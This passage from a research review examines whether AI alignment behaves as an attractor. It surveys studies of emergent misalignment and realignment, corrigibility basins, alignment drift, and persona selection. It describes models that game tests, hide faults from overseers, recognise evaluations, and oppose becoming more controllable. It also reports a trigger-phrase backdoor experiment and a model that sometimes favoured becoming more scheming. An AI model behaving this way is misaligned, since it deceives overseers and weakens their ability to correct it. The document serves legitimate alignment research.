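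A spring-like pull towards the pretrained level would not by itself explain why the models changed places. If each score moved back at a speed proportional to its distance from that level, the model that started higher would stay higher all the way down. The positive training must have changed the models in some way that the score didn't measure, as happened in Huang and colleagues' experiments on relearning.

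### Towards pretraining or towards harm

Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, with negative training first and positive training second, and again observed elasticity. But they tested this only on the sentiment of film reviews, so the original study didn't show that a harmful model rebounds towards safety, although its theory suggests it should.

Huang and colleagues misaligned three base models and then trained them on benign answers. Misalignment fell steeply within a few steps, and the length of the harmful training made little difference. Safe models also lost their safety quickly when trained on unsafe answers. The researchers conclude that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are both unstable.

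They explain this by dividing the effect of a training step into a "driving force" from the new data and a "rebound force" from the model's current answers. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

R = −S·P₊ + (1 − S)·P₋,

where S is the probability of an aligned answer. P₊ and P₋ measure how concentrated the model's aligned and misaligned answers are on a few possibilities. If both are 0.5, R is −0.4 for a model that is 90 percent aligned and +0.4 for one that is 10 percent aligned. The force opposes whichever behaviour dominates.

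Each training step makes the text in the data more probable and, to compensate, makes the model's current output less probable. The rebound force is the second effect, so it can't act by itself. If the data exactly matched the model's own output, the two effects would cancel and, on average, the model would stay where it was. A restoring force towards harm would require a training process whose net effect is to bring the harm back.

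The theory also predicts that alignment will be easier to undo if it came from a narrow range of examples. In the formula, raising P₊ from 0.5 to 0.8 changes R for the mostly aligned model from −0.4 to −0.67. Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to varied styles. Among models with equal safety scores, those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later training was unrelated to safety. The researchers call this "consistency evidence" because they couldn't measure the forces themselves in models of this size.

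Bach and colleagues tested elasticity in their study of which harmless examples weaken safety. They used KL divergence to measure how far two fine-tuned models were from their pretrained and aligned versions.

| Model | Examples used in fine-tuning | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mid-sized gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
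| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mid-sized gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, training on the examples with the largest gradients left the model closer to its pretrained version and further from its aligned one. But most of these examples had very short answers, whereas aligned models tend to give long ones. The data's format may have moved the models towards pretrained behaviour even if they have no general tendency to return to it.

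The researchers also checked whether the gradients of these examples pointed from the aligned weights towards the pretrained ones. They found a modest tendency in some parts of the final layer (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers.

Elasticity, to the extent that it exists, is a tendency to return to earlier behaviour, and whether it makes a model more harmful depends on what that behaviour was. Pretrained models do not reliably refuse harmful requests, so elasticity can weaken refusals learned later. If a model recently became misaligned through training on bad advice, elasticity helps to realign it. It would make realignment harder if the model's usual behaviour after pretraining were already harmful.

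### Reading the four tests together

Every successful realignment run in these studies traces a path from harmful weights to nearly harmless ones, so the runs provide evidence on the barrier test. Training can get over small rises in the loss, but the runs were so short that a high barrier on the corrective data is unlikely. They don't show whether there is a barrier on the harmful data, because none of the studies compared harmful and harmless weights that fit those data equally well. The studies also provide no evidence on the perturbation test, because none of them added random noise to a harmful model's weights.

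The longest run testing whether misalignment returns used 10,000 benign conversations. Misalignment kept falling as the model trained on more benign data. It did return in experiments by Rao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, but those models were training on harmful data again. The same data also misalign a previously aligned model, so the return isn't evidence of a basin that persists after training on harmful data stops.

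Only the history test suggests that misalignment leaves a lasting trace. Realigned models relearned harmful behaviour faster the longer they had been exposed to it, and the realigned GPT-4o gave a few misaligned answers under the coding prompt that the original model did not. The second comparison isn't quite a history test, because the original GPT-4o hadn't been trained on the same 10,000 benign conversations. Training a copy of the original on those conversations would provide the missing control.

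Realigned models keep a lasting trace of misalignment but do not become misaligned again under benign training. This fits neglect better than a restoring force. It also fits the persona explanation, in which realignment weakens a harmful character without removing it.

The trace may depend on when the harmful data appeared, as well as how much there was. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) pretrained models on the same amount of misaligned data in different schedules, then fine-tuned them on aligned examples only. Their ordinary output looked aligned after every schedule, but on prompts designed to trigger the misaligned behaviour, misaligned completions were more probable after one schedule than another.

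## Whether alignment attracts across successive versions of a model

Developers usually test a model, look for the causes of any problems, change the data or the training method, and train a successor, sometimes with the model's help. This is a fourth process, alongside computing through the layers, training and generating text. Its state is the whole design of the system, including the weights, the training data and the training methods. Its update rule includes the people who decide what to change and any model that advises them.

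An attractor here would be a kind of design that successive versions approach even if the early ones don't match it. It needn't be a minimum of any loss function, because developers can change the loss function between versions.

### The pull towards corrigibility

The best-known candidate for such an attractor is corrigibility, meaning more than willingness to accept correction. In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) calls an AI system corrigible if it helps its overseers find out whether they built it right, fix any mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep control of their resources.

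He argues that when an ordinary agent helps to design another agent, it prefers a successor that shares its own preferences. If it has learned a distorted version of its overseers' preferences, the successor inherits the distortion and may add more. A corrigible agent instead prefers a successor that shares the overseers' preferences. Even without knowing exactly what those preferences are, it can know that the overseers would like the next version to get them right.

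A simple model shows how this could produce a basin. Let e(n) be the distortion in version n, and suppose each redesign adds a new distortion of 0.1. With ordinary agents, the total grows by 0.1 each time. If corrigible agents and their overseers also remove half of the old distortion, then

e(n+1) = 0.5·e(n) + 0.1,

and the distortion settles at 0.2. Now suppose that an agent helps in this way only while its distortion is below 1. A series of versions that starts at 0.8 goes to 0.5, then 0.35, and approaches 0.2. A series that starts at 1.2 goes to 1.3, then 1.4, and keeps getting worse. One drastic redesign that added 1 instead of 0.1 would take a version from 0.2 to 1.1, which is outside the basin. Christiano allows for this. He compares the versions to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who stay on course unless they jump to a different part of the landscape.

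The pull toward alignment comes from the agent's preference for being corrected, together with the overseers' ability to correct it. Gradient descent may carry out the changes, but it doesn't determine their direction. If the agent stops reporting its faults, or the overseers can't repair them, the pull disappears even if training continues.

Christiano expects the basin to be broad because an agent needs only a rough understanding of people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them or ignore the off switch. But he cautions that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility, so developers have to choose designs in which such changes are unlikely. He also warns that learned corrigibility, like other learned behaviour, can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that an agent that accepts correction only because it shares its overseers' long-term values may turn against them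 if its values differ even slightly from theirs.

In *0. CAST*, Max Harms (2024) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist modification, since a modified agent might not pursue them. He argues that corrigibility is almost unique in being useful without giving the agent this reason. An almost corrigible agent should therefore help its developers make it more corrigible. Unlike Christiano, Harms doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge automatically when developers train a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

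Harms also describes an opposing force. Corrigibility may be "anti-natural", so that almost corrigible systems learn to be less corrigible over time. He doesn't know which force would be stronger. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) warns that more capable systems will tend to escape human control because many different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining power (instrumental convergence).

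There is almost no evidence on which force is stronger. Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had tested his proposal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a related method for turning nearly any goal into one that accepts updates. The method produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid-based simulations and in language models that received the goal in a prompt. These experiments tested whether one system accepts correction, but a basin would require successive versions to become more corrigible.

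### Overseers with faulty values

Wei Dai (2022) points out in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that overseers can be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, prefer advisers who agree with them, or use AI to try new experiences that turn out to harm them. A corrigible AI would then faithfully serve those distorted values.

Dai argues that such a system will end up with the right values only if there is also a basin around the values people would have if they weren't mistaken. If that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start slightly wrong and still end up with the right values. Corrigibility would then lose much of the advantage that Christiano claims for it.

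One commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and thin in others. In this view, a system that keeps checking its own reasoning for mistakes could remove them faster than it makes new ones. Another commenter thought corrigibility was still safer, because it makes people less likely to lock in the wrong values. Dai replied that overseers who don't want to hear objections could lock in bad values too.

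A third commenter suggested that the process could have several stable end points, because the AI helps shape the society in which people grow up, and those people then correct the AI. Each change could seem reasonable to the people of the time, yet together the changes could lead to a world that people today would reject, such as one in which everybody has an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. A basin around corrigibility would not prevent this, because the AI would be corrigible throughout.

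### Faults that tests don't reveal

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Jeremy Gillen, 2025) objects that correction would stop too early. Engineers depend on tests to notice a problem, understand it and design a repair. Once they have fixed everything the tests reveal, correction stops for lack of what Gillen calls fuel, even if serious faults remain.

He compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship when the only place to test it is a lake. The builders can easily find and repair leaks, high drag and poor handling under load. But the ship has to survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear, and a lake has no such storms. The builders therefore have to estimate the largest stresses waves can cause, work out how strong each part must be, test the parts separately, and allow for salt, rust and human error. If they only repair what goes wrong on the lake,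 the ship won't be strong enough.

The lake stands for a laboratory where an AI system has little power and hasn't thought about how to improve itself. The storm stands for its situation after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen uses examples from human psychology to illustrate faults that might appear only in the second situation. People can fail to notice a desire until they are able to satisfy it. They can drop habits that pleased their parents and teachers after examining those habits closely. They can also seek the approval of an imagined mentor, who is easy to fool.

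Suppose a design has 100 faults, of which tests can reveal 80, and each new version repairs half of the visible faults that remain. After seven versions, fewer than one visible fault remains on average, along with all 20 hidden ones. A repair may also hide a fault instead of removing it. The easiest repair is to train against examples of the bad behaviour, and Gillen notes that this may only teach the model to pass the test. If a fifth of the repairs hide faults in this way, the number of hidden faults eventually rises to 36 while the test results keep improving. Something similar happened on a small scale when GPT-4.1 gave aligned answers to standard questions but misaligned ones to prompts that resembled its insecure-code training.

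Gillen doesn't think the AI's help would make much difference. An AI that wants to serve its developers might report some of its own faults, but like them, it would usually have to guess how it would behave under new conditions.

He also gives the case for continuing to repair faults. Developers can improve every part of the process, for example by studying models' internal workings and learning to predict how training data affect behaviour in new situations. Every fault they remove should improve the odds. Gillen agrees but expects the benefit to level off quickly as the visible faults run out.

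A more specific proposal is to move through the new conditions slowly, testing and retraining the AI as it takes on more research. Gillen replies that an AI capable of doing this research could recognise the tests and pass them even after it had come to prefer not being corrected. Others hope to find faults by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Gillen thinks many faults wouldn't appear in that reasoning until conditions had changed, and that retraining could remove the evidence of a fault without removing its cause.

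A commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice a problem as it emerged and report it while it still wanted to help. Gillen accepted that this could sometimes happen but expected most of the changes to be too sudden or too messy for that. The commenter pointed out that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with doubts along the way, and Gillen agreed the analogy was decent.

Another commenter asked whether the argument assumed that the AI wasn't corrigible underneath. Gillen called this closer to a conclusion than an assumption. Systems with many different motives would pass the same tests, so passing them doesn't show that a system has the intended motive.

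Roger Dearnaley is more optimistic. His *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* argues that misalignment in something people have built is a design flaw and ought to be corrected like any other. His *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* adds that a sufficiently capable agent that starts close enough to alignment could work this out, or be persuaded of it, and would then converge to full alignment. In the comments on Gillen's post, he similarly argued that a more capable AI could do more of the correcting itself. Gillen replied that the errors an AI would correct by itself were never the important ones.

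Gillen concludes that building advanced AI in this way is "near guaranteed to fail". This is a very confident claim to base on a thought experiment, in which he imagines how an intelligent system might work and looks for faults that would pass every test. He admits that someone looking for such faults may come up with many implausible ones. The ship example also gives some reason for hope, because engineers can imitate some effects of the ocean. One commenter suggested putting damaged bolts in warm seawater to get ten years of rust in about a month. It is still unclear whether AI developers can find similar tests for the effects of greater power and self-improvement.

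The argument did persuade Harms, who has added a note to *0. CAST* acknowledging a critical flaw in the "attractor basin" metaphor. One difficulty is that two systems can be almost equally corrigible but very different in design. If neural networks could be almost corrigible but never completely so, reaching full corrigibility would require a different kind of system, and a change that large could end outside the basin.

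### Alignment drift

A more pessimistic hypothesis is *alignment drift*, in which repeated modification makes each version less aligned than the last, even when developers select each one for seeming aligned. Gillen's hidden faults, by contrast, could persist without getting worse.

One reason to expect drift is that developers modify models for many purposes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that a change to a model's parameters can alter its behaviour on any task, not just the one that prompted the change. Developers can select against these side effects only when they can see them.

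Suppose each modification lowers both true and apparent alignment by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and developers keep the candidate that seems best out of ten. The best of ten is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so apparent alignment rises by about 1.04 points per round. If the correlation between true and apparent alignment is ρ, the average change in true alignment is

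−0.5 + 1.54ρ.

With a correlation of 0.2, true alignment falls by 0.19 points per round, or nearly 4 points after twenty rounds, even as test results keep improving. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises by 0.27 points per round. Selecting models that seem aligned can therefore fail or succeed, depending on how closely test results track true alignment. If Gillen is right, the correlation should fall as developers remove the faults their tests can reveal, but better tests could raise it again.

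There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Developers train for alignment as well as choosing between candidates, and this training can repair damage from earlier changes. A successor trained from a new base model doesn't inherit its predecessor's weights, so faults can carry over only through reused data and methods, or through work the predecessor did on the new version. But a developer who keeps fine-tuning the same weights has to contend with any elasticity that pulls the model back towards pretrained behaviour.

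The published comparisons of successive models don't show a consistent decline in alignment. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight releases from four model families. Attack success rates rose by 8 percent for GPT models and 10 percent for Claude models, but fell by 7 percent for Pixtral and 5 percent for Qwen. For the GPT models, attacks that combined text with other media became more successful, while text-only attacks became less successful. With about two releases per family, a trend is hard to distinguish from a single good or bad update.

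Measurement error makes small changes harder still to detect. Models vary their answers and AI judges make mistakes, so two tests of an unchanged model can give different results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* measures this noise, then fine-tunes two models on medical advice with varying shares of harmful answers. Training on harmful advice produced far more self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests than training on correct advice did. The method can therefore detect deliberately caused drift, but this doesn't show how much drift ordinary development causes.

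*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports that models kept the words for their core values through many rounds of self-modification, but warns that their behaviour may not have stayed aligned. Claude stopped modifying itself immediately, while GPT-4o continued for 101 rounds. None of the models considered chance variation in its own tests, and each treated a single generated conversation as decisive. A model could therefore make itself worse while confident that it was improving.

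*SAHOO* (2026) reports no catastrophic alignment failures on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 rounds of improvement per task. Safeguards monitored the system for drift, so the result doesn't show that the system would have stayed aligned without them.

### Asking models how they would like to change

If models help design their successors, it matters what changes they would choose. In late 2025, *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI which changes they would want. It argues that if alignment is an attractor, models should welcome changes that make them more aligned and resist changes that make them less aligned. These preferences should also be stronger than their preferences about capability, or a model might give up alignment to become more capable.

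The test used 173 traits, such as "honest", "deceptive", "intelligent" and "slow". For each trait, the author asked the model how much it would want developers to modify it to have more of the trait, and how much it would want them to modify it to have less. The model answered on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly want). Asking each question five times gave about 1,700 answers per model.

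The author scored each trait from −2 to +2 for alignment and for capability, reversing the scores for questions about having less of a trait. A third score, taken from published human ratings, measured how pleasant the trait's name sounds. This score was needed because aligned traits tend to have pleasant names, so a model that simply favors pleasant words will favor "honest" over "treacherous".

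A *partial correlation* corrects for this. If r is the correlation between a model's answers and alignment, p the correlation between its answers and pleasantness, and q the correlation between alignment and pleasantness, the corrected value is

(r − p·q) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)).

With r = 0.6 and both p and q equal to 0.7, the corrected correlation is only 0.22. The table shows nine of the 22 models.

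| Model | Correlation with alignment | Correlation with capability | Alignment, corrected for pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4, with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.53 | −0.11 |
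| Grok 4.1 | 0.04 | 0.45 | −0.29 |

All the models opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. After the correction, the correlation with alignment stayed positive for every model except xAI's six Grok models. It became negative for those six, though for two of them the difference from zero wasn't significant. Grok 4.1 was also inconsistent, answering 1 in one run and 5 in another when asked about becoming "more scheming".

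The published margins of error are too narrow because they were calculated as if repeated answers to the same question were independent. With 346 distinct questions, the 95 percent range for GPT-5-Mini is about 0.68 to 0.78, instead of the reported 0.71 to 0.75. The gap between GPT-5-Mini and Grok 4.1 is still far too large to be explained by this wider range.

### A target or an attractor

Most of these models say that they want to be aligned, and *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* considers two explanations. Alignment could be an attractor that models would reach on their own, or a target that developers hit through careful training. It favours the second, because an attractor should have drawn in every company's models, and Grok 4.1 showed no sign of this.

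A reader replied that Grok may have been moving towards the same friendly character until xAI deliberately trained it away from that character. The author answered that any such pull must be fairly weak, since xAI overcame it.

Comparing companies can't settle whether alignment is an attractor across versions, because an attractor belongs to a particular update rule and the companies use different data and training methods. The differences between their models show that the result depends on training, but a model already disposed toward alignment might still preserve it if it helped design its successor. The agreement among the other four companies isn't good evidence for an attractor either, because they all aim for a similar helpful assistant.

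The scoring is also open to dispute. It counts "obedient", "docile" and "submissive" as aligned, and "independent", "autonomous" and "self-improving" as misaligned. A model that chooses "independent" over "docile" therefore gets a lower score even if it has no harmful goals. The correction for pleasantness probably strengthens this effect, since most people would find "independent" the more pleasant word. The effect may explain part of Grok's negative scores, but not why Grok sometimes favored scheming.

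Most models wanted to be more helpful, honest and ethical, with average answers of 3.9 to 5.0, but were neutral or opposed to being more controllable, obedient or submissive, with averages of 1.2 to 3.8. These control traits matter for Christiano's argument, which depends on an agent's willingness to accept correction and not on its general kindness. The answers are a poor sign for a basin around corrigibility, although a model could accept correction without wanting to be submissive.

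The most serious limitation is that the answers may not predict behaviour. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and the answers in this test had no consequences. GPT-4o answered that it somewhat opposed becoming more sycophantic, yet users had widely criticised it for flattering them. Gemini 3 Pro gave neutral answers about becoming more autonomous or self-improving, and its reasoning about self-improvement cited worries from AI safety research. It may have learned those worries as part of its character, or it may have recognised what kind of test it was taking.

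*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* suggests fine-tuning models towards traits they say they oppose and measuring whether they are harder to change in that direction. This would show whether their stated preferences affect training. To test for attraction across versions, researchers could put several models, some less aligned than others, through the same series of redesigns, with each model helping to choose the changes to its successor. If there is a basin, the less aligned models should become more like the others.

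## Whether the metaphor explains a persistent character

Saying that a chatbot is in a harmful attractor state doesn't explain why it gives cruel answers month after month if the only evidence for the attractor is that the cruelty continues. It just repeats the observation. Molière mocked this kind of answer in *The Imaginary Invalid*, where a would-be doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

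### What would make it an explanation

Calling something an "attractor" starts to explain it once researchers name the state, give a rule for how that state changes, and measure how far it can move and still return. Together, these must yield a prediction that could fail.

A conversation's tone is a simple example. Suppose a fraction a of any departure from the usual tone remains after each reply. Researchers insert a remark that makes a conversation 4 points more hostile than usual, and after the next reply it is 2 points more hostile. This gives a = 0.5, so a remark that adds 8 points should leave a difference of 1 point after three replies. If the difference is still 6 points, the explanation is wrong. The explanation isn't circular, because the researchers measured a with one remark and used it to predict the effect of another.

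For a basin in weight space, the return test can supply a prediction that one experiment could refute. Suppose someone changes a misaligned model's weights so that its rate of misaligned answers falls from 40 to 10 percent. The prediction might be that 200 steps of training on ordinary conversations will bring the rate back above 30 percent. But no result could refute the claim that "the model is stuck in a bad attractor", because if the model improves, one can always reply that the basin was shallow.

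### The same weights every time

A constant character usually has a much simpler explanation. A model's weights do not change while people use it, so every new conversation starts from the same weights. If the model gives a misaligned answer to some question 20 percent of the time, usually between 175 and 225 of the next 1,000 people who ask it will get one. The rate stays the same from month to month without anything pulling it back.

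This explanation works just as well for a harmless character. It also predicts that how often the character appears should not drift if nobody changes the model, its system prompt or its sampling settings. The idea of an attractor adds to the explanation only where a state is changing, as in a long conversation or during further training.

Frozen weights do not explain why a model has its particular character. They don't explain, for example, why training on insecure code also led a model to suggest hiring a hitman.

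### Selecting a character

One answer starts from the base model, which can continue text in many voices. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals. If the text looks like a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the model instead continues with the assistant's answer.

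Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The three Anthropic researchers claim no originality for the idea, which other writers had discussed since at least 2022. In the formal statement of the persona selection model, a base model has a probability distribution over the characters that the Assistant might be, and each training example serves as evidence about which one it is. If x is the user's message and y is the reply in the training data, the probability of a character c changes roughly according to Bayes' rule:

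P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c).

Suppose a model initially assigns 99 percent probability to a well-meaning assistant character and 1 percent to a malicious one. The well-meaning character would put an undisclosed security flaw in its code 1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the malicious one. One flawed training example raises the probability of the malicious character to 34 percent, and a second raises it to 96 percent. The malicious character also gives cruel advice about marriage, so training on insecure code makes that advice more likely too.

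If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a class, both characters would have supplied it, so the probabilities would have stayed at 99 and 1 percent. This matches the original control experiment, in which such requests largely prevented broad misalignment. Developers can use the same effect by rewriting training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

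The account also covers some stranger results. A model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, such as by stating that the United States has 38 states. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock goal from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that goal.

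Bayes' rule predicts the number of examples poorly, however. With the probabilities above, each secure example only halves the odds of the malicious character, so it would take about 34,000 secure examples to cancel 6,000 insecure ones, but OpenAI's researchers needed at most 200. Unlike an ideal reasoner, fine-tuning evidently doesn't give all past examples equal weight. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is strictly a kind of Bayesian updating.

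The account can also become circular. "It is malicious because training selected a malicious persona" explains no more than "it is in a harmful attractor" unless something other than the malice identifies the persona. Marks and colleagues allow for several exceptions, which makes the account harder to refute. In one answer, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then correct. Marks and colleagues suggest the model was trying to portray a character with contradictory beliefs and doing it badly. They leave open whether a model has goals of its own behind the character and don't claim that the Assistant is a single, consistent persona.

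### Where the two accounts differ

The persona account is about which behaviours occur together, and the idea of a basin in weight space is about whether training returns a model to those behaviours, so both could be true of the same model. If they are treated as competing explanations of a persistent harmful character, they lead to different predictions.

| | Selection of a character | Harmful basin in weight space |
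|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | The character strengthens from the first bad examples | A brief exposure wears off in later training, but a longer one tips the model into the basin |
| Reversal | Good examples from many subjects weaken the character | Harm returns after small corrections, until one is large enough to move the weights out |
| Context | A prompt can bring out another character | No prediction, because prompts do not change the weights |
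| Other models | Models pretrained on similar text have similar characters available | Depends on each model's loss, so the minima need not match |

The evidence on reversal favours selection, since training on correct health advice realigned a model trained on insecure code, and benign training did not bring the misalignment back. A basin is compatible with the effect of context, such as the coding template that brought out remaining misalignment, but doesn't explain it.

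Speed is harder to judge. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how the first training step would change the probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. In 69 percent of 75 groups of questions, a step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. But the difference was only about 7 percent of an effect that both kinds of training shared, and a step on ordinary chat data favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the step on insecure code.

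After full training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for the educational versions, the opposite of what the persona account predicts. Seeing the effect early in training wouldn't settle the question, because weights moving into a basin also start changing at the first step. The missing experiment is to train briefly on bad data, continue with neutral data, and see whether the effect wears off.

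Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Training had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. However, all three versions started from the same model and were trained on advice. Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code.

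Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four different open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. This is better evidence of similarity across models, but similar features do not show that the models' weights lie in similar places in weight space.

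### Whether the character exists before the harmful training

If fine-tuning selects a character, researchers should be able to find that character in the model before fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for it by having the aligned Qwen model process the same answers twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects and found that the differences lay along largely the same few directions.

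Ordinary harmful fine-tuning then made 27.7 percent of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout training, none were misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the reckless-speaker directions to the original model, without harmful training, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

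This is strong evidence that harmful fine-tuning uses something already in the model, but weaker evidence that it uses a malicious character. The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have destroyed the ability to portray reckless people, or characters in general. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, which suggests that a trained model can also express the behaviour in other ways.

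Selection also implies that a fixed amount of bad data should do more damage when it covers more subjects, because somebody who gives bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code is more likely to be malicious than somebody who gives bad advice about only one of them. When Nadaf tested this, training on four subjects together raised the probability of misaligned answers more than merging four separately trained models did. But the extra effect was smaller than the threshold Nadaf had set in advance, and it did not show up reliably in the answers the model wrote.

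Nadaf used a model that had already had alignment training, so the results don't show that pretraining supplied the character. Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin by matching the features that control misalignment to a million web documents from an open pretraining collection. The matches included many stories about villains and domination. This doesn't prove that those stories created the features, but Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tice and others changed the pretraining data directly. The finished assistant behaved worse when they added more descriptions of badly behaved AI and better when they added descriptions of well-behaved AI.

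### One character or several

A single stable character would also give the attractor metaphor something definite to refer to. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that misaligned models have one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B either on incorrect advice about health, careers and cars, or on answers GPT-5 wrote when instructed to be openly malicious.

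The models trained on malicious answers became much more misaligned, showed the same character in subjects outside their training data, and kept nearly all their general knowledge. Those trained on incorrect advice scored close to zero for misalignment and lost some knowledge. Su and colleagues conclude that misalignment comes from learning a disposition more than from learning errors.

The way the comparison was set up favours that conclusion. The malicious answers are openly malicious, and the score counted only answers that showed clear intent to harm people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, not answers that were merely wrong. A model that imitates openly malicious text will score higher on such a test whether or not a single disposition produces its answers. In other studies, incorrect advice caused considerable broad misalignment.

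In another experiment, they trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger phrase and 500 harmless answers to prompts without it. The malicious character appeared when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so the same weights supported two characters, and the prompt determined which one appeared.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether misaligned models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled, repeating this 150 times. To measure behaviour, they asked 350 questions ten times each and counted how many questions got at least one harmful answer.

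| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models also differed when they were asked to pick their own answer from a pair. The one trained on financial advice picked 99 percent of its most harmful answers. The insecure-code model picked 97 percent of its harmless answers but only 14 percent of its most harmful ones. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different harmful datasets do not produce a single malicious persona. A preliminary analysis of activations supports this conclusion, since the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were nearly at right angles.

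A malicious character might lie about being malicious, so the models that called themselves aligned could be portraying a consistent liar. To avoid circularity, that explanation must predict which datasets produce liars. Concealed harm in the training data isn't enough to predict this, because bad medical advice also conceals its harm, yet the model trained on it readily chose the misaligned description.

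### Whether the ability to play characters breaks down

Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente (2026) call this "persona-model collapse" in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They gave models 100 roles, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and had them answer 30 moral questions in each role on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per question.

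They summarise the ratings in two scores. *Moral susceptibility*, S, measures how much the average ratings differ between roles. *Moral robustness* measures how steady the ratings are when the same role answers the same question again:

R = 1/σ̄,

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings. If σ̄ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, R falls from 10 to 2.5, a drop of 75 percent.

In an earlier version of their study, Costa and Vicente reported that training on insecure code lowered R by an average of 65 percent across four models and raised S by 55 percent. Training on secure code lowered R by less. The revised version replaces one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1, which had answered most of the open-ended questions with code after fine-tuning. In this version, R falls by 75 percent after training on insecure code and by 60 percent after training on secure code. Most of the drop therefore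 comes from fine-tuning in general, and only about 15 percentage points are specific to the harmful data.

The rise in S also fits poorly with the idea of collapse. The characters' ratings moved further apart, whereas a model losing its ability to distinguish characters might be expected to produce more similar ratings. Costa and Vicente attribute the rise to cruder, all-or-nothing answers. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 73 percent afterwards, compared with 48 percent after training on secure code.

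One of their results counts against the idea that training on insecure code selects a villain. Without a role to play, most of the insecure-code models rated every kind of moral concern highly, including care and fairness, whereas the original models rated care and fairness low when they played toxic characters.

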